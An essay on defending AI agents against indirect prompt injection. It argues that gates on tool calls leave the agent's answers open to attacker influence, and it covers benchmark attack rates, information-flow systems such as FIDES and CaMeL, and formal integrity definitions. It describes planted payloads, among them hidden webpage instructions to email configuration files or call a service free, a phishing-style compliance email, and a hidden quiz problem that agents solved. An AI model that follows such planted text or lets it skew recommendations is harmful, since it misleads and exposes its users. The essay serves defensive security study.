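# Can an AI agent's reading be made harmless while its reasoning is still influenced by what it reads?

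## Agents that read untrusted text, and the proposal to guard only their actions

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can look things up and take actions as well as reply. People use agents to write code, search the web, sort email and compare products. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, some of whom write text intended to influence it. One family of defences leaves the model open to this influence and restricts only what the agent can do afterwards, such as sending messages, making payments or deleting files. These defences may not be enough, because agents also give advice that people act on.

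### The agent loop

The loop starts with a user's request, for instance to find out whether a flight is late and let a relative know. The program adds this request to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from. The context also holds the operator's standing instructions and a list of tools. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for software to carry out an operation, such as running a search, making a payment or sending an email. Ordinary code runs the operation and adds the result, which may be a whole web page, to the context. The model then runs again, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes an answer. An answer here means anything the agent shows a person, including a summary, a plan, a recommendation or a request for approval.

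The model only writes text, and separate code carries out its tool calls. An engineer can therefore put a check between the tool call and the operation. This check, called an action gate, allows each call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

An agent's input has no comparable dividing line. The program turns the operator's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved web page into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Developers label the parts by origin and train models to give a web page less authority than a user, but this learned tendency can fail. Databases once had a similar weakness, when attackers typed database commands into the name field of a web form and the database ran them. Programmers fixed that by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so that the database stores a malicious "name" as text instead of running it.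 Language models have no such separate channel, and it isn't clear that users would want a strict one, because an agent asked to follow the installation steps on a page has to take instructions from the page.

### Indirect prompt injection

Untrusted content is text or other data that someone besides the user or operator could have written or altered. An indirect prompt injection is text that an attacker places in such content to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that the attacker needs no access to the system and can simply leave the text where the model will later retrieve it. Before then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker would type malicious prompts into the model directly.

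Greshake and colleagues tried this on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. An attacker can deliver an injection by ordinary means, such as pushing a web page up the search rankings, emailing someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or getting a victim to copy and paste a passage. A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one. When the Bing chatbot ran in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser, instructions on the open page affected it even when the user could not see them. The researchers argued that, for a system that retrieves text, processing an untrusted page is much like running an untrusted program.

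Most of the harms on their list involve the agent doing something it should not, such as leaking private data, spreading malware or opening a way into other systems. But concern about what an agent tells its user is also as old as the study of these attacks. Under "manipulated content", they described an attacker who gets the model to summarise a document wrongly, hide particular sources or include undisclosed advertising. In their trials, the model sometimes ran further searches for evidence to support the planted claim. They expected users to believe such answers because the models sound confident and seem impartial, and they thought the risk was greatest where answers are hard to check, as with long documents or a foreign language.

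### From filtering inputs to limiting consequences

The natural first defence is a filter, a second program that inspects each incoming page or email and removes anything that looks like an attack. Filters catch crude attempts, but OpenAI's March 2026 post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* explains why the company does not rely on them alone. Early attackers could add instructions for visiting agents to a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed. As models got better at ignoring such instructions, attackers turned to social engineering, which means giving the target a plausible reason to do the wrong thing.

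The post reproduces one such email, which outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. It opens with a pleasantry about the week and mentions the restructuring materials from last Thursday's meeting. It then lists a few ordinary office tasks, such as finalising job descriptions and checking a budget, followed by a statement that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for thorough research on that day's emails about a new-employee process.

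The email's wording does not reveal that it is an attack, since real companies restructure and their staff do send personal details to compliance systems. To recognise the attack, a filter would need information about whether the Thursday meeting took place and who runs the web address at the end. OpenAI concludes that spotting a developed attack of this kind is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier had already written that no existing agentic system was secure against these attacks, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog that August.

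If some attacks will get through, the remaining option is to limit what they can achieve. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Customers will lie to this worker, and a few will make threats. The employer provides rules but still expects that somebody will eventually talk the worker into a refund they should not get. So the company's software flags likely phishing emails and caps the amount any customer can receive, whether or not the worker believes the customer's story.

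OpenAI combines this with source-sink analysis, an older idea from security engineering. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For an agent, the source is usually a page or an email. The sink may be sending a message to a third party, following a link or using some other tool. Blocking either one stops the attack, but an agent that reads nothing from outside is not much use, so the defender works mainly on the sink. One of OpenAI's measures, Safe Url, checks whether information from a conversation is about to reach a third party. (A link's address can carry data, so merely opening the link can deliver a secret to whoever runs the site.) ChatGPT then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the step and has the agent try another way.

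The proposal is to let the agent read anything but restrict what it does. The restrictions range from requiring a person to approve every payment to information-flow designs, which track where each piece of data came from and limit its use accordingly. This approach has considerable appeal because the designer does not have to settle whether the model can distinguish honest text from dishonest text. A spending limit in ordinary code works even against lies that nobody has thought of yet, and it is short enough for an engineer to check line by line.

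### How well models resist in late 2026

Reported figures for how well models resist injections have improved, and a reader might wonder whether gates still matter much. Many of the figures come from system cards, in which developers report how they tested a model, and from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results on 37 Gray Swan scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which the benchmark's makers had picked because they worked across many models. Against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with fifteen. On a nearly identical set of attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a success rate of 8.5% within fifteen attempts for the new model, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own automated indirect attacks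 now fail 99.79% of the time.

Even a 0.1% success rate is useful to an attacker, who can, as Anthropic points out, send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the benchmark rate held in practice, the attack would succeed against about one of those thousand agents.

Tests with a fixed set of attacks also overstate how safe an agent is, because a real attacker can adapt. Anthropic therefore used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that trains on the same scenarios it is tested on, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks. The strongest version of the attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 tasks. When Anthropic added probes, which flag suspicious tool results before the model acts on them, the success rate fell to 12.80%, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 tasks. All the successes without probes came through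 an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a cybersecurity filter intervenes. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and no attack on those worked. That is an impressive result for Fable 5.1, but customers are also exposed to the older model. Anthropic considers this attacker much better placed than a real one, who would not have the test scenarios to practise on.

Results for browsing are better still. No browser attack succeeded against Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covered that result and noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved. On the newer set of 110 browser environments in the Fable 5.1 card, 2.09% of attack attempts on Opus 5 succeeded with the extra safeguards off. With them on, none succeeded against either Opus 5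 or Fable 5.1. Those safeguards include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so the perfect score can't be credited to the model alone.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9. Attacks have also developed, and *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

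For the present question, how these tests define a successful attack matters more than the exact percentages. The Gray Swan scenarios concern irreversible harmful actions: stolen data, destroyed data, compromised systems and unintended payments. One of PromptArmor's example tasks has an agent analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy, but the attacker objectives the company names are data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. A page that only led the agent to recommend the wrong bonds would achieve none of these objectives.

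### The answer is also an output

An agent can read a hostile page, make no forbidden tool call and still show the user an answer that the page has influenced. The user's screen is therefore also a sink, meaning a point where data takes effect. Action gates generally don't block output to the screen, because people run agents to get answers.

Suppose a company's purchasing manager asks an AI assistant to find a supplier of industrial pumps. The assistant reads ten pages, one from each supplier. It can search and read freely, but a gate stops it from paying anyone or sending any email until a person approves. It then writes a recommendation, and the manager acts on it. An attacker who wants the contract controls only one of the ten pages and can't change the other nine, the company's instructions to the assistant, or the gate.

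Suppose the attacker uses a web page to order the assistant to pay a deposit at once. A current model would very probably ignore the order, and if it did not, the gate would hold the payment. Now suppose the attacker instead uses the page to cite made-up test results, argue at length that sensible buyers put delivery time before price, or ask any AI reader to rank the attacker's firm first. The assistant puts that firm at the top of its list. The gate does not intervene, because the assistant has only read ten pages and written one answer, all of which is permitted. The manager then places the order through the company's normal channels and on the manager's own authority, so the attacker gets the contract even though no rule has failed.

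The company also cannot solve this by making the assistant ignore what suppliers write, because the assistant could not compare suppliers if their pages had no influence on it.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the purchasing case. A provider could write only the content attached to its own product. It could not change the recorded facts about any product, see the user's private information or gain new permissions for the agent. In that content, the provider planted general instructions to keep the product in focus, connect it to whatever the agent knew about the user's needs and offer follow-up help with it. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, supplied the personal reasons from information it was entitled to use, and the user made the final choice.

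Wang and colleagues compared this text with neutral content over 144 test cases, in each of three agent environments and with each of six simulated users. In all 18 combinations, the users chose the target product more often with this text than with neutral content. On average, the share of cases in which they chose it rose by 77.4 percentage points in one environment, 47.0 in another and 33.7 in the third. The simulated users were language models, so a human purchasing manager might be harder or easier to persuade.

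## What it means for reading to be harmless and for reasoning to be influenced

The comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which only the provider's text changed, also gives a definition of influence. Untrusted content influences an agent if the agent does or says something different when only that content changes and the request and the operator's instructions stay the same.

In the purchasing example, this means running the assistant on all ten supplier pages, then again with the attacker's page swapped for a plain one. If the ranking changes, the attacker's page influenced it. If the ranking stays the same but a sentence of the explanation changes, the page influenced only the explanation. If nothing changes, this version of the page had no influence, though another version might.

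Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs on identical pages can also differ. The comparison therefore has to be between frequencies over many runs. Write *q* for the request, *d* and *d′* for two versions of the untrusted content, and *Y* for the output. The change from *d* to *d′* influences the output when

P(*Y* | *q*, *d*) ≠ P(*Y* | *q*, *d′*).

Influence in this sense is neither good nor bad. A price that moves a firm up the list has influenced the assistant, whether the price is accurate or a lie.

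### Noninterference

Security researchers have a name for the complete absence of influence. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982, and Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restated it in a form that is easy to apply. Suppose strangers and staff share a computer system. The strangers do not interfere with the staff if nothing they do can change any output the staff later see. To test this, take a sequence *α* of actions by everyone and make a copy with the strangers' actions deleted, an operation Rushby calls purging. Then have a member of staff perform some further action *a* after each version. The system is secure if the result is always the same:

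test(*α*, *a*) = test(purge(*α*, staff), *a*).

Noninterference has been useful for protecting military secrets, where the purged actions are those of people with access to the secrets and the observer is someone without clearance. The same equation can protect integrity, meaning freedom from tampering, if the roles are reassigned so that the purged actions are those of outsiders who might tamper. For an agent, let *Z* be the outputs that need protection, such as payments. Noninterference then requires P(*Z* | *q*, *d*) = P(*Z* | *q*, *d′*) for every request *q* and every pair of contents *d* and *d′*.

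Rushby valued this kind of definition because it states what a system must achieve without naming a mechanism. Earlier definitions described particular access controls, and people could build systems that followed those rules as written but were still plainly insecure. An action gate is also a mechanism, so it helps to state its purpose separately.

The integrity side of the problem has its own founding text, MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force. Until then, military computing had concentrated on who may read information, and Biba asked who may change it. One of his examples is a database of interstate roads. Many unimportant programs can safely read it, but military planners depend on it in an emergency, so very few people should be able to alter it. Biba counted supplying false data as a way to sabotage a system,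 and compared indirect sabotage to hiding poison in food.

Biba gave programs and data integrity levels and described several policies for using them. Under strict integrity, a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and modify only data no more trustworthy than itself. A purchasing assistant under this policy could never open a supplier's page. A low-water mark policy lets the program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. Biba found that the low-water mark policy had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could become unable to change files it needed and would have to start again.

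The ring policy comes closest to an action gate. It fixes each program's level, lets the program read data of any level and restricts only what it may modify. Biba acknowledged that, because nothing outside the program controls what it reads, the program has to check the data itself and somebody has to verify that it does so properly. That was reasonable to require of ordinary code in 1977, but nobody has a method for verifying that a language model checks everything it reads. An agent behind an action gate can therefore read anything, as the ring policy allows, but without the safeguard Biba required.

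### Three senses of "harmless"

The most demanding sense of "harmless" is that untrusted content has no influence on anything, including the answer. An assistant that met this standard would rank the pump suppliers the same way if all ten pages were blank. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) considers full noninterference too restrictive even for protecting secrets, because an agent that had read anything confidential could in effect no longer write anywhere public. The corresponding rule for integrity would stop an agent from telling its user anything once it had read a web page.

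A more practical sense of "harmless" is that untrusted content has no influence on gated actions. The protected outputs *Z* are then only the tool calls that someone has judged consequential, and the agent's answer may vary freely. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and can refuse a consequential tool call shaped by untrusted data. They treat responses to the user as "inconsequential", but say a designer who disagrees can check those too. That default is sensible for someone who wants a message sent to the right address, but not for the purchasing manager, for whom the response is the consequential part.

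What the manager really wants is for the pages to influence the assistant only in ways the manager would accept. A lower price should move a supplier up the list, and a note addressed to AI readers should not. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give a formal version of this idea, which they call judgment integrity. Let *J*(*q*, *d*) be the agent's decision, such as a ranking or a review score, and let *δ* be something an attacker adds to the content. The addition is task-irrelevant if it leaves unchanged the answer that a correct reasoner would give. Judgment integrity requires that, for every task-irrelevant *δ*,

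*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*).

Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers. Somebody inserts a sentence into a paper saying that leading experts consider it the best work in its field. This adds nothing to the paper's technical contribution, so the score should not change. If the score rises, the agent has failed, even though it made no unauthorised tool call. Qu and colleagues assessed eleven defence systems against this property. None guarantees it, and six do not address it.

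They anticipate the complaint that judgment integrity is too vague. They reply that it is bound to be harder to pin down than a rule about tool calls, because tool calls and their arguments are structured objects that software can compare with a policy, and judgments are not. They think that naming the property still exposes a gap that other definitions hide. They also anticipate the complaint that no real system could satisfy it, and answer that it is a target, much as formal verification sets a standard of correctness that most software never reaches. Both replies are fair, but the definition also assumes that a correct answer exists. Two sensible buyers may disagree about whether a cheap pump next month beats an expensive one tomorrow, and then there is no single ranking for the attacker's text to leave unchanged.

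Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, avoid this difficulty by letting a policy specify what the agent may use. They require that the probability of a given violation, such as revealing a secret or choosing a forbidden action, differ by at most a small amount *ε* between the attacker's content and harmless content. This applies only when the two contents match in everything the policy permits the agent to use. The definition works well for secrets and forbidden tools. But if a user asks for a summary of a document, the policy permits use of the whole document, so a version with a true price and one with a false price don't match, and the definition doesn't limit how differently the agent may treat them.

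### Four routes of influence

Content can influence an agent as evidence. For example, an agent might rank a pump higher because a page lists its service interval as 20,000 hours. People send agents to read pages for this purpose, but an invented figure would influence the ranking in the same way.

Content can also work as an instruction, as when the page includes a command for AI systems to rank the firm first and the assistant obeys. Qu and colleagues distinguish this case, in which the agent mistakes data for a command, from manipulation of the agent's judgement, which may involve no command.

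A text can influence its reader through framing and selection without containing a command or a falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate. A supplier can similarly give a pump's success rate instead of its failure rate, or leave out the conditions in which it fails.

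Finally, content can redefine the task. Suppose the attacker's page has a "standard checklist for comparing pumps" that includes a certificate only the attacker's firm holds. The assistant adds a column for the certificate and fills it in accurately for all ten suppliers, but the attacker has chosen one of the criteria for comparing them.

Real attacks can mix these routes. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, for example, the provider's instructions changed which considerations the agent showed the user.

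### Hard cases

In September 2026 Adrian Saxton, who runs a system of several agents at home, published a fake council web page about bin collections. The page, described in *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026), gave an annual charge of £52, with £40 for a second bin, and contained six instructions for AI readers. Saxton hid five of them from human visitors, for instance in white text on a white background, and put the sixth in a visible note. The instructions included running a command, emailing configuration files to an outside address and telling the user that the subscription was free. Two of the six never reached a model because the software that extracts text from web pages dropped them, but the instruction to say the subscription was free did.

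Saxton then asked about the bins in three ways: from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could write files and send email. All three reported the £52 charge, listed the four instructions they had received as untrusted text, and did not act on them. Saxton checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents.

The hidden text still influenced the answers by the comparison test, because without it the agents would have had no instructions to list. But a user would welcome such a warning, so eliminating all influence is the wrong goal. Saxton was pleased with the result but does not rely on it, because a refusal that the model chooses is "a behaviour, not a control". The control is a program outside the model. Once a run has read a page, the program blocks writing, sending and running commands for the rest of that run, which is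 close to Biba's low-water mark. The program would not have helped with the charge, because an agent could have replied that the service was free without writing a file or sending an email.

Saxton had also written the £52 charge. The agents rejected the false claim written as an instruction but accepted the charge, which appeared as ordinary text on the same fake page. They had no obvious reason to doubt it, since council pages do list charges.

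A false price is therefore harder to deal with than a hidden instruction. Suppose the attacker's page lists a pump at £700 when the firm will really charge £900. The assistant reads the figure, compares it correctly with the others and puts the pump first. Whether this violates judgment integrity depends on what the correct reasoner is supposed to know. If the reasoner has only the ten pages, it would also put the pump first, so the false price counts as relevant and the assistant has done nothing wrong. If the reasoner knows the true price, the false one would not influence it, so the assistant has failed, although reading the pages more carefully would not have helped. The manager would accept influence from prices in general but object to this one, and the assistant can't act on that objection without information from another source.

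*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a test in which the planted text was neither false nor harmful. Howard's group made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second also had invisible text in the PDF layer that software reads. This text contained a request for AI solvers to identify themselves, a request for a cryptographic signature, a line from *The Shining* and a sixth problem, to solve *t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0. The group gave each version to two assistants, Claude and Codex, in fresh sessions, with the same request for a complete worked answer sheet.

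Both assistants solved a sixth problem on the altered quiz but not on the plain one. Neither supplied the signature or the film quotation, or visibly identified itself as the hidden text instructed. Codex wrote that it treated notes directed at AI as document content and not as instructions, yet it correctly solved the extra problem. With one run per assistant per version, the test can't give a failure rate, but it shows that an assistant can refuse to take orders from a document and still let the document's contents determine how much work it does.

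Whether a teacher would mind the extra answer is debatable. The request was for a complete answer sheet, and the hidden problem might be left over from an earlier draft. Claude's sheet noted that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, so a teacher could cross out the answer. Without that note, the teacher would have had an unexplained answer to a question no student could see.

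A true but one-sided review is the hardest of these cases to classify. Suppose a reviewer has tested the attacker's pump and sincerely recommends it but, for fear of putting buyers off, doesn't mention that its seals wear quickly in hot water. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation". The persuader believes the conclusion and gives honest reasons for it, but deliberately withholds a fact that the reader might count against it. The reader must also have no compelling reason to expect the omission. Buyers expect salespeople to leave out drawbacks, so the same omission on the supplier's own page would not qualify.

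This distinction depends on knowing the source of a claim, which an agent can leave out. A manager who reads the supplier's page sees the logo and discounts the praise, but an assistant may report that the pump is reliable without mentioning that the supplier wrote this. The manager would have accepted being influenced by a known sales page, but may not accept being influenced by the same claim when it seems to come from a neutral assistant.

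### When influence is manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most philosophical accounts of what separates manipulation from honest persuasion under three ideas: manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people, or pressures them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave an influential version of the first idea, defining manipulation as hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Critics point out that people commonly call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, even though both are hard to miss.

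It is unclear what conscious awareness would mean for a language model, which can read text that a person can't see, such as white text on a white background. The definition is more useful when applied to the user, who sees the answer but usually not the pages behind it. But it is then too broad, because the nine honest suppliers also influence the manager through pages the manager never opened. The definition should depend on whether the manager could easily find out about the influence, for example because the assistant names the source of each claim.

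Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something in a way that breaks the manipulator's own norms for belief, desire or emotion. A supplier who invents test results fits this well, since the supplier knows that nobody should believe them. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails where it matters most. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle accepts that trickery covers only some clear cases and pressure covers others, and he looks for an explanation that unites them.

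The norms of belief are easier to apply to a model than the concept of awareness, because an engineer can check whether an answer goes beyond the evidence in the pages without deciding whether the model believes anything. For wants and feelings, the nearest equivalent is the weight the agent gives to each consideration, which ought to come from the user. An engineer can also test for pressure and framing by removing a page's urgent tone, or changing "90% reliable" to "10% failures", and checking whether the agent's ranking changes. If it does, the wording influenced the ranking, since the facts stayed the same.

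Readers can't always tell from a text whether its writer intended to manipulate them. Noggle's trickery and Breakey's deliberate omission both depend on what the writer knew and wanted, and two writers can produce the same page for different reasons. One reviewer might not mention a pump's seals because he wants to protect a sale, and another because he never tested the pump in hot water.

### Why useful reading leaves room for an attacker

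These distinctions allow a short argument about what any defence can achieve:

1. Reading is useful only if some output varies with what the agent reads.
2. An attacker writes part of what the agent reads.
3. The agent cannot always tell honest content from dishonest content.
4. So an attacker can change some of the agent's outputs.

The conclusion follows because an attacker can imitate an honest source. Suppose an honest supplier could write a page that would put its pump at the top of the assistant's list. If the attacker copies the form of that page and fills it with equally plausible but false claims, the assistant has no basis for treating the two pages differently, so it will favour the attacker as often as it would have favoured the honest supplier. The argument assumes that the attacker controls some of the content that matters to the task, such as a supplier's page in a comparison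 of suppliers.

An attacker who imitates an honest page can get only the outputs that an honest page could have produced. No honest page about pumps should make the assistant pay a deposit on the spot, so the argument gives no reason to think that a gate on payments must fail. It does apply to the assistant's answer, which honest pages are supposed to influence.

An agent can do some tasks without its planning model reading the content. Costa and colleagues give the example of sending a user the top three emails in their mailbox as a chat message. The agent can plan the whole job from the request, and ordinary code can move the emails. In such tasks, which they call data independent, a stranger's email cannot affect the choice of tools, though the user still reads it. If the user wants a summary instead, a quarantined model, which has no tools, can write it while the plan stays fixed, but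 the summary will still depend on what the emails contain.

Reading only authenticated sources keeps attackers out when the sources are both known and trustworthy, as with a company's own price database, and then the argument doesn't apply. Authentication is less useful elsewhere because it establishes who wrote something, not whether it is true. The pump supplier in the example is a real firm writing on its own website, so a digital signature on the page would change nothing. Courts know who files each document, yet Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff had hidden prompt injections in court filings and hid more after being caught. An assistant could avoid interested parties by reading only neutral sources, but interested parties are often the only ones who know the current price.

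The most serious objection is that models' judgement keeps improving. Saxton's agents recognised every instruction that reached them, and a capable model can also compare a supplier's figures with a testing laboratory's, notice that a price is far below the market or say that it could not confirm a claim. These checks reduce the number of lies that work, but they cannot stop them all, because for some claims the page is the only evidence. The assistant could give unconfirmed claims little weight, but this would hurt an honest new supplier with a better pump as much as it hurts a liar.

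All of this is equally true of a human assistant who reads ten supplier pages, and companies employ such people anyway. The argument shows that some influence will remain, but not how much harm it will do. That depends on how easily an attacker's text influences agents in practice and how readily people follow what agents tell them.

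## What a gate on actions guarantees and what it leaves open

An action gate needs a rule for deciding which tool calls to allow. A spending cap depends only on the amount, but few useful rules are that simple. Emailing a file to a colleague is fine if the user requested it but may be theft if the instruction came from a web page, and the call looks the same in both cases. The code around the model must therefore determine whether untrusted content could have led to the call. Since 2023, researchers have designed several systems that do this, some with mathematical guarantees. The guarantees mostly cover which calls an agent makes and where its data goes. They cover much less of the text in an allowed call or the answer shown to the user.

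### Two models, one of them without tools

A simple way to stop untrusted text from influencing tool calls is to keep it away from the model that makes them. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may take control of it at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes data around.

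Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model outputs a command to fetch it. The controller fetches the email, stores its text under the name VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then outputs a command to summarize VAR1, so the controller runs the quarantined model on the text and stores the result as VAR2. The privileged model writes a one-line reply containing the name VAR2, and the controller replaces that name with the summary when it displays the reply.

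An email with instructions to delete the inbox therefore never reaches a model that could delete it. The instructions can still reach the user through the summary, as Willison warned in the original post. In his example, injected text causes the assistant to encode private data as a string that looks meaningless and tell the user to paste it into a website in return for a funny picture of a monkey. The user sends the data, so the assistant makes no forbidden call.

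The pattern also leaves tool calls vulnerable, and researchers at Google DeepMind designed a system called CaMeL to address this. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document at an address found in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so text hidden in the notes can make it supply the attacker's address instead. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a short program, and a special interpreter runs it while tracking where each value came from. If the recipient's address isn't trusted under the user's policy, the interpreter can ask the user before sending anything.

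### Labels and rules in FIDES

FIDES, the Microsoft system that treats answers as inconsequential, does this tracking with labels. Every piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more cautious label of each type. Writing ⊔ for "combined with",

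trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted,

{Ann, Ben, Cara} ⊔ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}.

So a report based partly on an untrusted web page is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both of its sources may read it.

Tracking is harder with a language model because its output doesn't show which parts of the context produced it. FIDES conservatively gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. One untrusted email then makes every later tool call by that model untrusted, including calls the email didn't influence.

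Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for the gate. Under the rule for consequential actions, a call such as a payment may run only if the choice of tool and all its arguments (the values that go with the call, such as the recipient and the amount) are trusted. Under the rule for confidential data, a call that sends information may run only if everyone who would receive the information is allowed to read it.

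The confidentiality rule alone doesn't prevent an injection. An email could still make the agent send a message, but only to people already entitled to read it. The rule for actions alone would let private data go to an outsider whenever the agent made the call in a trusted context, since the user presumably intended that. A designer who wants both protections can require a call to pass both rules.

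If FIDES did only this, an agent would lose most of its useful tools as soon as it opened an email. It therefore uses Willison's idea of replacing text with a name, called a variable, but only when the text would worsen the context's label. It can do this for individual fields. In one banking test, the planner (the model that decides on tool calls) could read the dates and amounts of recent transactions, but their subject lines stayed hidden in variables because strangers can write them.

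The planner can pass a variable to another tool without reading it or have a quarantined model process it. It can also inspect the variable, which puts the real text into its context. From then on, the planner's calls count as untrusted, and the gate blocks the consequential ones.

### A safe call with an attacker's words in it

One of the example tasks in the FIDES paper is to summarise the top three emails in a mailbox and send the summary to the user as a Slack message. FIDES handles it as follows:

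1. The planner calls the email tool and asks for three emails. They are untrusted, so FIDES stores them in a variable and gives the planner only its name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable and labels it untrusted.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool, with the user as the recipient and the second variable as the message.
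4. The gate checks the call. The planner's context contains only the user's request and the names of variables, so the choice of tool and the recipient are trusted. The gate allows the call, and FIDES inserts the summary as the message goes out.

The strictest version of the rule for actions would block this call because one of its arguments, the message, is untrusted. FIDES lets a designer set the requirement for each argument separately, so a messaging tool can require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message.

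The call then counts as safe. Whatever the three emails contain, they cannot add a recipient, start a payment or make the agent skip the summary and do something else. But the person who wrote one of those emails may have shaped every word the user receives. Costa and colleagues note that an email could instruct the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. They suggest that a designer worried about this can require the message to be trusted too. That would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the task, since a summary of untrusted emails is always untrusted.

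A user would notice an empty summary, but the same email could instead make the model leave out a colleague's warning about a missed deadline, and the call would pass the same check.

The answer on the screen gets even less scrutiny than the Slack message. FIDES treats responses to the user as "inconsequential", so it checks its policies only just before tool calls. A designer could cover the answer too by running the check as soon as the planner proposes any step, including the final step that gives the answer. This is a small change to the software, but the designer would still have to decide what the check should require.

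### What the proofs establish

The formal guarantee behind FIDES, called explicit secrecy, covers the direct copying of secret data but not what people can infer from an agent's decisions. Suppose an agent reads a confidential email about a merger and sends a journalist the company's public press kit only if the merger is going ahead. The agent has copied nothing secret, but a journalist who knows the arrangement learns from receiving the kit that the merger is going ahead.

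To state this precisely, let *g* be the combined effect of a particular series of tool calls on the stored data, and write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ when two possible states of that data agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that

if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

The definition holds *g* fixed. It requires those calls to have the same public effect whatever the secrets are, but it doesn't cover cases where a secret led the agent to choose them.

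Noninterference would count that choice as a leak, but Costa and colleagues judged noninterference too restrictive for a useful agent. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise. The compromise seems reasonable for secrets, since copying out a whole mailbox does far more damage than leaking a hint through the order of some calls. With integrity, though, an attacker often wants to influence the decision itself.

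In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) also finds noninterference too strict. If a user authorises an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, the assistant violates noninterference even when it works as intended, because strangers receive private data. Dongol instead compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan behind the same gate but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can use injections to tell two possible secrets apart only if they could also tell them apart by writing to the reference agent.

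An email ordering the assistant to send the calendar is harmless by this standard, because a genuine meeting request would have gotten the same calendar. If the assistant has a password reset code and an email makes it include the code in its reply, it fails the standard, because no email would get the code from the reference agent.

Dongol's main theorem is that every plan is relatively secure if a gate removes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restores them. This holds for any model, however readily it follows injected instructions, provided that each injection triggers a single tool call and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can see the content and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing. Proof-assistant software has checked every step of the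 proof. Saxton's home system follows much the same rule, blocking writing and sending for the rest of a run once the agent has read a web page.

The timing of the withdrawal matters. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan has the agent read an email, then give up its sending tool, and only then read a secret. Before the agent gives up the tool, an injection in the email can still make it send out private data it remembers from an earlier session.

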